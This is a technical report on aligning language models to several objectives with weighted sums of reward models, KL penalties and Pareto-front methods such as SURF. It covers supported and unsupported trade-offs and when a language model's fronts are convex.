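# Weighted sums and Pareto-front methods for aligning language models to several objectives

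## How is a language model trained towards several objectives at once?

Multi-objective alignment is the training of a language model towards several qualities at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. These qualities often conflict. For example, a model that refuses every doubtful request is harmless but of little use. Developers usually combine the qualities in a weighted sum, a method also called linear scalarization. They score each response on every quality, multiply each score by a number that sets how much that quality counts, add up the results, and train the model to raise the total. Each quality with its own score is an *objective*, and the multipliers, which are never negative and sum to one, are the *weights*. Many papers also use "weights" for the learned numbers inside the network, but this report calls those *parameters*.

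### Reward models and the KL penalty

The scores normally come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that became widely known with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes its basic form in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and use them to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, they generate responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template, developers used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000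 in the last step.

A comparison carries no number, so fitting a score to it takes an assumption. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, people are expected to prefer each one half the time. With a lead of 1, they are expected to prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a lead of 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt has no effect, and a score of 4 has no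 meaning by itself. The more consistently people prefer one response to another, the further apart their fitted scores are.

A reward model is reliable only on text resembling the text it learned from. If training pushes too hard against it, the language model drifts towards responses that score well and read badly, a failure known as overoptimization; Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden changes of language and a glut of special characters. Developers therefore charge the model for straying. They treat it as a *policy*, a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses to a prompt, and compare it with a *reference policy* π_ref, usually the instruction-following model from which reward training started. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

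KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses y drawn from π

It is zero when the two policies agree, and large when the new policy often writes things that the reference policy would hardly ever have written. For a single reward, the task is then to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The number β (beta) is the strength of the *KL penalty*. A large beta holds the policy close to where it began, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. The penalty also helps to keep responses varied, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*, since a policy that only maximised reward could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Many other restraints have come and gone, but according to Lambert most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use this one.

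### Several rewards, one sum

With several objectives, developers fit one reward model for each. The BeaverTails dataset, for instance, holds separate human judgements of helpfulness and of harmlessness on the same answers, enough to fit two reward models. Every response now has a vector of rewards r = (r₁, …, rₙ), and the weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ) turn it back into one number, w·r = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write the resulting task as

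maximise E[w·r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Training on a weighted sum of rewards is the same task as training on one reward, with w·r in place of the single reward. The rest of the RLHF process is unchanged, which largely explains why the weighted sum became the default.

Changing the weights can clearly change a model's answers. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) asked a model which animals one can hunt for fun, under three settings of the weights. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, elk, bear and others. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

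Equal weights need not give objectives equal influence, however. Suppose that helpfulness scores run from −5 to 5 and harmlessness scores from −1 to 1, as can happen when people agree much more about which responses are helpful than about which are harmless. With weights of 0.5 each, the more helpful response then gets the higher combined score in most cases. Unless developers first put the rewards on a common scale, the weights are a poor guide to how much each objective will influence the trained model.

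### The policy that solves the problem

The weighted-sum task has an exact solution:

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(w·r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response, π_ref(y|x), by exp(w·r(x, y) / β), a factor that grows exponentially with the response's weighted reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(w·r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities sum to one.

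The proof is short. Both parts of the task are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into the average of w·r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Substituting the formula for π_w turns this, for each prompt, into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_w)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π_w. Rafailov and colleagues give this argument for an arbitrary single reward, and it applies unchanged to a weighted sum of rewards, which is itself a single reward. Zhou and colleagues use the formula in its weighted form, as does *MATO* (2026), a paper on adjusting models after training.

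The same weights can produce a mixture of behaviours or almost complete dominance by one of them, depending on beta. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give a detailed answer and to refuse. The detailed answer scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and the refusal scores 0 and 1. Weights of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness give weighted rewards of 0.75 and 0.25, a gap of 0.5. At a beta of 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of the detailed answer by e^(0.5/0.5), about 2.7, and its probability rises from 50% to 73%. At a beta of 0.1, the factor is e⁵, about 148, and the detailed answer is almost certain. At a beta of 5, its probability rises only to 52%.

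The formula assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real network has limited capacity and its training is noisy. It is also impractical to compute Z(x) directly, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the solution by trial and error.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets around Z(x) by running the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, in the case of one objective, it reads

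r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a probability of preference in terms of the language model alone, and developers can fit the language model straight to the comparisons, minimising

−log σ(β log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)))

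DPO does not use a separate reward model or require the language model to generate new responses during training. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Lambert puts DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in the comparisons made so far, but says it is still widely used because it is much simpler.

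### Domination, the Pareto front and hypervolume

Comparing models on several objectives takes some vocabulary of its own. Here are four imaginary models with average scores between 0 and 10.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | yes |
| B | 6 | 6 | yes |
| C | 3 | 8 | yes |
| D | 5 | 4 | no, B dominates it |

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B beats D on both scores, so there is no reason to pick D if only these two scores matter. A does not dominate D, because A is less harmless. The *Pareto front* is the set of score vectors that no achievable alternative dominates, here those of A, B and C. Choosing among these three requires judging how much helpfulness a gain in harmlessness is worth, and weights are one way to express that judgement. With weights of 0.7 on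 helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, A wins with 6.5 against 6 for B. B wins with equal weights, and C wins with 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness. D never wins, because B has a higher weighted sum whatever the weights.

Lee and colleagues point out that if every weight is positive, the model with the highest weighted sum must lie on the Pareto front, since any model that dominated it would have a higher sum. The guarantee weakens if an objective has a weight of zero, because another model may do better on that objective without doing worse on the others. With a KL penalty, a policy that is further from the reference policy might score higher on every objective, so the weighted sum only guarantees that no policy equally close or closer to the reference dominates the result.

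*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) notes that better data or a better algorithm could always raise the achievable scores, so a language model's true Pareto front is unknown and makes sense only relative to a training procedure. The fronts in published plots are the best points that some method reached.

To compare two such sets of points, researchers often reduce each to a single number, the *hypervolume*. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines it as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, bounded by a fixed reference point (unrelated to the reference policy). With two objectives, this region is an area. If the reference point is (0, 0), model A dominates a rectangle of area 8 × 3 = 24 and model C dominates one of area 3 × 8 = 24. Their overlap, a square of area 3 × 3 = 9, is counted only once, so the hypervolume is 24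 + 24 − 9 = 39. Adding B raises it to 48. Adding D as well doesn't change it, because B already dominates the entire region that D does.

A set of points has a larger hypervolume when the points lie farther out and spread along the front, and a set that dominates another has the larger hypervolume. When neither set dominates, the ranking can depend on the reference point. Measured from (0, 0), A and C together score 39 and B alone scores 36. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) follows a common rule that places the reference point below the worst scores on the front, by a tenth of the range on each objective. For the models in the table, that point is (2.5, 2.5), from which A and C together score 5.25 and B alone scores 12.25. This reverses the ranking, so a hypervolume means little without its reference point.

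### Two complaints against the weighted sum

Critics of linear scalarization say that it may miss good trade-offs because, depending on the shape of the Pareto front, some models on the front may not score best under any choice of weights. They also object that it fixes a single trade-off at training time, so each new choice of weights requires another training run and another model to store.

Lee and colleagues traced a front between harmlessness and helpfulness by training a model with 7 billion parameters eleven times, once for each step of 0.1 in the weights. The eleven runs took 102 hours on one A100 graphics processor, while the methods they compared that do not retrain for every choice of weights took 9 to 20 hours. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives, since steps of 0.1 give 11 combinations of weights for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four.

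Even a developer who wants only one model, with one balance for everybody, will find it hard to know the right weights beforehand. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, describe a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, but who may still find that a model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 does not behave as intended. So developers train, look at the result, change the weights and train again. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this "a semi-blind manual process". They object that engineers have to guess at a trade-off that the decision makers (a government, in their example of a water reservoir) should choose after seeing the alternatives, and that a later change of mind requires retraining.

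A developer may not need a separate training run for every point on the grid of weights. Kim and colleagues prove that a model trained for one choice of weights is also nearly optimal for nearby choices, so a small, well-chosen set of models can replace the whole grid. Their guarantee applies to the value of the weighted sum, including the KL penalty, and two models with almost the same value can still differ noticeably in how often they refuse.

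## Why can a weighted sum miss good trade-offs?

A weighted sum can pass over a sensible compromise whatever the weights are. Three responses to a single prompt are enough to show this. Suppose that a model must give exactly one of them, and that the weight on helpfulness is w and the weight on harmlessness 1 − w. (The letters are new, and have nothing to do with the four models compared earlier.)

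| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a full answer | 1 | 0 | w |
| B, a refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| C, a cautious partial answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

None of the three dominates another, so all of them are on the Pareto front. However, C never has the highest weighted sum. It always scores 0.4, while at least one of A and B scores 0.5 or more because w and 1 − w add up to 1. C comes closest at equal weights, the natural choice for a compromise, but even there A and B each score 0.5.

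Weights set how much of one objective makes up for a loss in another, and no choice of weights gives C the highest score. Moving from C to A gains 0.6 of helpfulness and loses 0.4 of harmlessness, so C scores higher than A only if harmlessness counts more than 1.5 times as much as helpfulness. Similarly, C scores higher than B only if helpfulness counts more than 1.5 times as much as harmlessness, and both conditions can't hold together. Yet a user who wants at least a little of each quality would pick C. Hayes and colleagues object to a single summed reward in general because some human preferences are not linear, and no choice of weights expresses them.

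The weighted sum misses C because C's scores are too low, not because C lies in the middle. If C scored (0.6, 0.6), it would have the highest weighted sum for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Supporting lines

A drawing makes the general rule visible. Plot each response as a point, with helpfulness r₁ on the horizontal axis and harmlessness r₂ on the vertical one. All points with the same weighted sum c lie on a straight line,

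w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂ = c

with slope −w/(1 − w). The weights fix the slope, and a larger c moves the line outwards. To maximise the weighted sum, slide the line outwards until it is about to leave the achievable points behind. The last point it touches is the winner, and a line in this position is a *supporting line*. The same picture appears in an old manual for MATLAB's *Optimization Toolbox*, with the warning that solutions in a dent between two touching points are not available.

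C sits in such a dent. The straight line from A to B passes through (0.5, 0.5), above and to the right of C, so a line sliding outwards at any downward slope passes C before it has passed both A and B. If a rubber band were stretched around all the achievable points, weighted sums could only pick points on the outer side of the band. Points of the Pareto front that maximize the weighted sum for some weights, like A and B, are called *supported*, and the rest, like C, are *unsupported*. With three objectives, the line becomes a plane, but the argument is otherwise the same.

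A point is unsupported if some average of other achievable points beats it on every objective, which can be checked without a drawing. The weighted sum of an average is the average of the weighted sums, so at least one of the averaged points must score at least as high as the average, and therefore higher than the point in question. Here the midpoint of A and B is (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives.

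In *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, Geoffrion (1967) worked out when a weighted sum misses nothing important. His first theorem holds for fronts of any shape. If all weights are positive, the point with the highest weighted sum is on the Pareto front, and moving away from it can gain only a bounded amount of one objective per unit lost in another. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, for example, no alternative offers more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness given up. Geoffrion called points with such a bound *properly efficient*.

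His second theorem is the converse, and it requires convexity. Any blend of two allowed options must also be allowed, and it must score at least as high on each objective as the same blend of their two scores. Every properly efficient point then maximizes the weighted sum for some set of positive weights. The toy example fails the first condition because exactly one response must be chosen, so blends are not allowed.

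The points that Geoffrion excluded are unusual. In his example, a small step x away from the point gains x² on one objective and loses only x³ on the other, so the gain per unit of loss, 1/x, grows without limit as the step shrinks. Few decision makers would want to stop at such a point. If the problem is convex, with continuous objectives and a closed set of options, weighted sums can also produce scores arbitrarily close to those of any such point.

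A weighted sum can miss nearly the whole front. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) tried sixteen evenly spaced weights on ZDT2, a standard test problem in which both objectives are costs, and found only two distinct solutions, the two ends of the front. On the front, the costs are t and 1 − t², with t between 0 and 1. Their weighted sum, w·t + (1 − w)(1 − t²), is a curve that bends downwards, so its lowest point is always at t = 0 or t = 1. With Chebyshev scalarization, a rule that can also select C, the paper found sixteen distinct solutions.

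Reinforcement learning has the same gap when a policy must always take the same action in the same situation. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that some Pareto-optimal policies of this kind do not maximise any weighted sum. Policies that choose at random, as language models do, are different, so a separate argument is needed to establish whether their fronts have such gaps.

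### Jumps on a straight front

Even when a front has no dents, it can be hard to choose weights that lead to a particular point on it. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions, scoring (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), and policies that can choose between them at random. The average scores of these policies fill the straight line between the two points, and every point on that line is supported.

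All mixtures of the two actions lie on one supporting line, so at w = 0.5 they tie, each with a weighted sum of 0.5. At w = 0.49 the best policy always takes the first action, and at w = 0.51 it always takes the second, so the solution jumps from one end of the front to the other. A developer who wants a 70/30 mixture cannot select it by choosing a weight, because it is optimal only at w = 0.5, where every other mixture is optimal too. The weighted sum covers this front completely in theory, but Qiu and colleagues judge it hard to control in practice, since an algorithm would have to find all the tied solutions and not just one.

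A KL penalty turns the jump into a steep slide. In the earlier example of a reference policy split evenly between a full answer and a refusal (A and B here), the trained policy gives the full answer with probability σ((2w − 1)/β). At a beta of 0.1, this comes to:

| Weight on helpfulness | Probability of a full answer |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 98% |

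So a weight of 0.7 produces full answers 98% of the time, and a developer who wants 70% needs a weight of about 0.54.

### Uneven steps on a curved front

On a curved front, each point has its own supporting line, so the solution no longer jumps as the weights change. Evenly spaced weights still give unevenly spaced results. In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) explained that each weight selects the point where the front has a certain slope, and the slope need not change at a constant rate along the curve. They worked backwards from several assumed fronts and found that evenly spread points often require very uneven weights.

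Suppose, for instance, that the best achievable harmlessness is r₂ = 1 − r₁² for each level of helpfulness r₁ between 0 and 1. The slope of this front is −2r₁. Setting it equal to −w/(1 − w), the slope that the weights impose, gives

r₁ = w / (2(1 − w))

which reaches 1 at w = 2/3. Every weight above 2/3 therefore gives the same result: helpfulness 1 and harmlessness 0. Here a weight of 0.7 buys 100% of the achievable helpfulness and none of the harmlessness. Equal weights give 0.5 and 0.75, and a weight of 0.25 on helpfulness gives only 0.17 of helpfulness, with harmlessness still at 0.97.

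Hayes and colleagues describe the same problem in designing a power system. They warn that a designer who wants to double the system's average output may not succeed by doubling the reward for output, because the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear.

Kim and colleagues point out that an even grid can also be too coarse for small weights. If its steps are 0.1, a user whose true weights are 0.95 and 0.05 may end up with 0.9 and 0.1, which doubles the smaller weight. Their algorithm, PALM, uses finer steps for small weights. It trains a model for a new grid point only if no existing model is guaranteed to be good enough there, and it removes redundant models at the end. In their experiments, the resulting sets of models generally came closer to the best weighted sum than sets of the same size built from evenly spaced weights.

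That does not make them evenly spread along the front, and PALM does not aim for an even spread. In the toy example, A and B alone are a perfect set by the weighted-sum standard, because one of them is best for any weights, but the set offers nothing to a user looking for a compromise.

### SURF: choosing weights by distance along the front

Jiang, Huang and Chen's method, SURF (Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front), keeps the weighted sum and changes only which weights it uses. They compare the weight to a dial that drags a point along the front. In some places a small turn moves the point a long way, and in others a large turn hardly moves it. If f(w) is the score vector of the best policy at weight w, the *traversal speed* is

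v(w) = ‖df(w)/dw‖

the distance that the point moves in score space per unit of weight. Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the *arc length* s(w), the distance covered so far. Dividing by the length of the whole front gives Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1), the fraction of the front behind the point. To place N + 1 models at equal distances, SURF reads this function backwards and uses the weights

wₙ = Φ⁻¹(n/N), for n = 0, 1, …, N

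On the curved front above, five models come out as follows.

| Evenly spaced weights | Scores | SURF's weights | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 0.25 | (0.17, 0.97) | 0.41 | (0.34, 0.88) |
| 0.5 | (0.50, 0.75) | 0.55 | (0.61, 0.63) |
| 0.75 | (1, 0) | 0.62 | (0.82, 0.32) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.67 | (1, 0) |

With evenly spaced weights, one of the five training runs duplicates another, and none lands on the lower half of the curve. The same function also lets a developer choose a position on the front instead of a weight. For example, a weight of 0.61 gives the point 70% of the way along this front.

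For a single prompt with known rewards and a KL penalty, Jiang and colleagues derive the speed exactly:

v(w) = (1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

Var(r₁ − r₂) is the variance, over the policy's own responses, of the gap between the two rewards. Scores here include the KL penalty. Changing w therefore has the most effect when the policy splits its probability between responses that make very different trade-offs, and almost no effect once nearly all the probability is on one of them. In the example with full answers and refusals at a beta of 0.1, the point moves about thirteen times as fast at w = 0.5 as at w = 0.7.

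For a real model nobody knows Φ in advance, and computing it exactly would require the very models that one is trying to choose. SURF estimates it during training:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights, which amounts to guessing Φ(w) = w.
2. Train one model per weight for a short while, continuing from where that model stopped in the previous round.
3. Measure each model's scores, and add up the straight-line distances between neighbours to estimate the arc length at each weight.
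4. Draw a smooth rising curve through these estimates and scale it to end at 1. This is the new estimate of Φ.
5. Move the old Φ part of the way towards the new one (30% in the experiments), read off new weights, and return to step 2.

The partial step keeps noisy scores from changing the weights too much. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for two objectives, the error in Φ shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor proportional to 1/N². The floor comes from measuring a curve with a limited number of straight pieces. The proof requires a problem that is convex after a suitable change of variables, enough training in each round, and a speed that never falls to zero. The front in the table doesn't meet the last condition, because the speed is zero above w = 2/3.

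The *coefficient of variation* measures how evenly the models are spaced. It is the standard deviation of the distances between neighbouring models divided by their mean, so it is zero when the spacing is perfectly equal. On Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world in which an agent trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it, SURF cut the coefficient from 1.09 to 0.08 and more than doubled the hypervolume. Many of the evenly spaced weights had produced almost identical routes. On Fishwood, where an agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood, the coefficient fell from 0.19 to 0.03 but the hypervolume hardly changed. Even spacing does not guarantee good scores, and there is little hypervolume left to gain when evenly spaced weights already cover the front well.

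The language-model test used summaries of Reddit posts. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters, on 4,096 prompts with a beta of 0.05. They froze the original network and trained only a small set of added parameters. One reward model scored the quality of a summary and the other its faithfulness to the post. After a shared start at equal weights, the baseline trained six models for 12 passes over the data each, at weights 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. SURF started from the same models after five passes and adjusted the four middle weights in seven rounds of one pass each, so each model was trained for the same amount under both methods.

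| Measure | Evenly spaced weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 3.76 ± 0.31 | 4.03 ± 0.35 |
| Coefficient of variation (lower is better) | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.30 ± 0.17 |
| Longest gap divided by shortest (lower is better) | 5.89 ± 1.15 | 2.93 ± 5.35 |

The evidence for better spacing is stronger than the evidence for higher hypervolume. The coefficient of variation more than halved, even when Jiang and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the scores. Hypervolume rose by 7%, which is less than the standard deviation of either figure. All the figures come from ten batches of only 64 prompts, drawn from the training data. The ± values describe variation between those batches, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. The ratio of longest to shortest gap is especially unreliable, because one unusually short gap in a batch can inflate it. Models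 merged from the two extremes did much worse in the same comparison.

Which distances count as equal also depends on the units. If one reward model's scores were doubled, distances along that axis would double too, and SURF would choose different weights. SURF with a weighted sum would still never select C, because no choice of weights can reach an unsupported point.

*SURFACE* (Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen, 2026) extended the method to more than two objectives, where the front is a surface and the aim is equal areas instead of equal distances. It also lets a developer request more models in one region of the front than in another. It divides the space of weights into small cells, estimates how much of the front each cell covers, and moves weights towards the cells that cover too much. Reducing the error takes more models when there are more objectives. With N adjustable weights and M objectives,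 the lower bound on the error is proportional to N^(−2/(M − 1)), so cutting that bound to a quarter takes twice as many models for two objectives, four times as many for three, and sixteen times as many for five.

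## Is a language model's Pareto front ever non-convex?

A weighted sum misses response C in the toy example because the model has to give one response and no other. Language models are under no such restriction. They sample their responses, so a model can give the full answer A half the time and the refusal B half the time. Its average scores are then

0.5 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

which beat C's (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. C is on the Pareto front of single responses, but a policy that always gives C is not on the Pareto front of policies, because the coin flip dominates it. For anyone who judges a model by its average scores, the weighted sum was right to pass over C.

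A set of points is *convex* if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A front with a dent, like the one where C sits, is non-convex. The textbook objection to weighted sums applies to non-convex fronts, so it matters for language models only if they have such fronts.

### Why mixtures fill the dents

The expected score of a policy on a prompt x is the sum of π(y|x) · r(x, y) over all responses y. This is linear in the probabilities. If a developer tosses a biased coin before each response, and uses policy π₁ with probability p and policy π₂ otherwise, the expected scores are

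p · E₁[r] + (1 − p) · E₂[r]

where E₁ and E₂ are the averages under the two policies. As p goes from 0 to 1, this point travels along the straight line from one policy's scores to the other's. The set of achievable expected scores therefore contains the line between any two of its points, which makes it convex. Every point on the front of a convex set has a supporting line, and the slope of that line gives weights for which the point has the highest weighted sum.

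Qiu and colleagues prove a stronger result for reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions. If policies may randomise, the achievable scores form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. A policy is then Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum with all weights positive. Because its sides are flat, the polytope has none of the exceptional points that Geoffrion had to exclude.

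The proof in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also shows how to obtain the weights. Let R be a Pareto-optimal score vector, and consider maximising the plain sum of scores over achievable vectors that score at least as high as R on every objective. R is the only such vector, so it is the solution. In linear programming, each requirement "at least as high as R on objective i" has a nonnegative multiplier λᵢ, and R maximises the sum with weights 1 + λᵢ over all achievable vectors. These weights are all positive, and dividing them by their total makes them sum to one.

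A single model can produce the same distribution of responses as flipping a coin to choose between the two policies. A construction in Grand-Clément's notes applies directly to text. The model averages the two policies' next-token probabilities, weighting each policy in proportion to the coin's probability of choosing it times the probability that it would have written the text so far. If a response begins with an apology, almost all the weight shifts to the policy that refuses, and the response continues as a refusal. This construction requires a policy that conditions on what it has already written, as language models do.

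Mixtures also reduce the number of policies a developer has to find. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, show that the corner policies are enough, because mixtures of neighbouring corners produce the rest of the front. Mixtures of corners that aren't neighbours can do worse. Among the four imaginary models in the first section, an even mixture of the ones scoring (8, 3) and (3, 8) gives only (5.5, 5.5), which is worse than the model between them at (6, 6). Roijers and colleagues conclude that developers need to search for the full Pareto front, including unsupported points, only when the user's preferences are unknown and may be non-linear, and the policy isn't allowed to randomise.

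All mixtures of A and B still tie at equal weights, as in the two-action example of Qiu and colleagues, so training could return any of them. A developer who wants the even mixture can get it more reliably by training one model to choose A and another to choose B, then tossing a fair coin to decide which model to use each time.

### From the theorem to language models

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, apply the argument to language models as part of the case for their method, which trains one model to serve all weights. Their theorem makes two assumptions:

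1. For every choice of weights, training reaches the maximum of the combined objective.
2. The model can represent every probability distribution over responses.

Zhong and colleagues consider both conditions easy to satisfy because language models can represent so much. From the second they derive a lemma that, for any two policies and any weights, there is a third policy whose scores are exactly the weighted average of theirs. They state it for expected reward with a KL penalty, DPO, and supervised training on example responses.

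The lemma is exact for expected reward alone. With a KL penalty, a mixture of two policies does at least as well as the two do on average, and usually better, because its KL divergence from the reference policy is never more than the average of theirs. The weighted sum can therefore still reach the whole front. For DPO, the step fails as stated because a mixture can have a worse loss than the average of the two policies' losses. The conclusion still holds if one instead averages the policies' log-probabilities and rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one, because the DPO loss is convex in the log-probabilities.

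Zhong and colleagues report convex fronts in experiments with up to ten objectives, which agrees with the theory. For models trained on weighted sums, this is weak evidence of convexity. If training finds the true maximum for each choice of weights, it produces only supported points, which would form a convex curve even if the real front had a dent between two of them.

### What the KL penalty changes

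The KL penalty removes the ties, so each choice of weights has one solution. As the first section showed, the penalised value of any policy π is below the best possible value by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_w), which is zero only when π is π_w. Jiang and colleagues combine this uniqueness with convexity to show that if each objective is the expected reward minus the same KL penalty, then every choice of weights gives one Pareto-optimal policy, and every Pareto-optimal trade-off comes from some choice of weights.

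In the toy example, suppose that the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and that both weights are 0.5. The weighted rewards are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. With a beta of 0.5, the best policy's probabilities are proportional to e^1, e^1 and e^0.8, or about 2.72, 2.72 and 2.23. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.355, 0.355 and 0.290. Expected helpfulness is 0.355 · 1 + 0.290 · 0.4, or about 0.47, and expected harmlessness is the same.

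| Beta | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected score on each objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.6% | 33.6% | 32.9% | 0.467 |
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0.471 |
| 0.1 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | 0.484 |
| 0.02 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% | 0.500 |

All four policies beat a policy that always gives C. Training adds little at a beta of 0.5, since the reference policy already scores 0.467 on each objective. With the penalty, there is a single best policy for each beta. As beta shrinks toward zero, that policy's probability of giving C also approaches zero, and the policy approaches the even mixture of A and B, which was one of many tied solutions without the penalty.

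The penalty has a less welcome effect on plots. Researchers often train several models at one beta and plot their rewards without the penalty. The toy example at a beta of 0.5 gives these points:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on helpfulness | 0.780 | 0.178 | 0.296 |
| Equal weights | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.004 |
| All weight on harmlessness | 0.178 | 0.780 | 0.296 |
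| Coin flip between the first and third | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.037 |

The model trained with equal weights lies slightly inside the line between the two extremes, so the plotted front has a dent, even though each model is the exact solution of its own task. The equal-weights model earns less reward because it stays very close to the reference policy. The dent disappears when the penalty is included, because the equal-weights model then scores 0.469 on each objective and the coin flip scores 0.460.

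Comparing policies at equal KL also avoids the illusion. The policies within a given KL distance of the reference form a convex set, so their expected rewards also form a convex set. But the distance can vary even when beta is fixed, and in the table it varies by a factor of about 70.

### Networks that are too small

The argument for convexity assumes that a network that can represent two policies can also represent their mixture, but a network with too little capacity may not be able to. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the effect of limited capacity in a simple case, a linear network that predicts several quantities from the same inputs.

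The network compresses its inputs into q shared numbers and uses them to compute a prediction for each of k tasks. When q is at least k, every task can reach its best loss at the same time, so the front is a single point. When q is smaller than k, fitting the shared numbers to one task can raise another's loss. Hu and colleagues analysed the two extremes of this case, q = 1 and q = k − 1.

A small example with q = 1 shows the difficulty. Three tasks have equally large best predictions, and each pair of these predictions has a correlation of −0.25. Each task's score is the share of its best prediction that the network reproduces. A specialist that uses its one shared number to fit the first task perfectly scores (1, 0.0625, 0.0625), and the specialists for the other two tasks follow the same pattern. The best balanced network, which scores equally on all three tasks, gets about 0.357 on each.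 No other network of this size beats it on every task, so it is on the Pareto front. But the three specialists' scores average 0.375 on each task, so the balanced network is an unsupported point, like C, and no weighted sum selects it.

Hu and colleagues show that, in general, the achievable scores for q = 1 lie on 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. Balanced solutions tend to lie where these surfaces meet, at the bottom of a crease. Whatever the weights, the weighted sum can increase from there in different directions along different surfaces, so its maximum is elsewhere. They call this "gradient disagreement".

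They also give a test for when the weighted sum reaches the whole front. For q = 1, it does so if one can reverse the signs of some of the tasks' best predictions so that no pair is negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions about the shape of the front, this condition is also necessary. With two tasks it always holds, since reversing one sign turns a negative correlation into a positive one. An experiment on two objectives could therefore miss the weighted sum's failure to reach the whole front. With three tasks, the condition fails whenever the product of the three correlations is negative, as in the example. For k randomly drawn tasks, the probability that it holds falls roughly as 2^(−k²).

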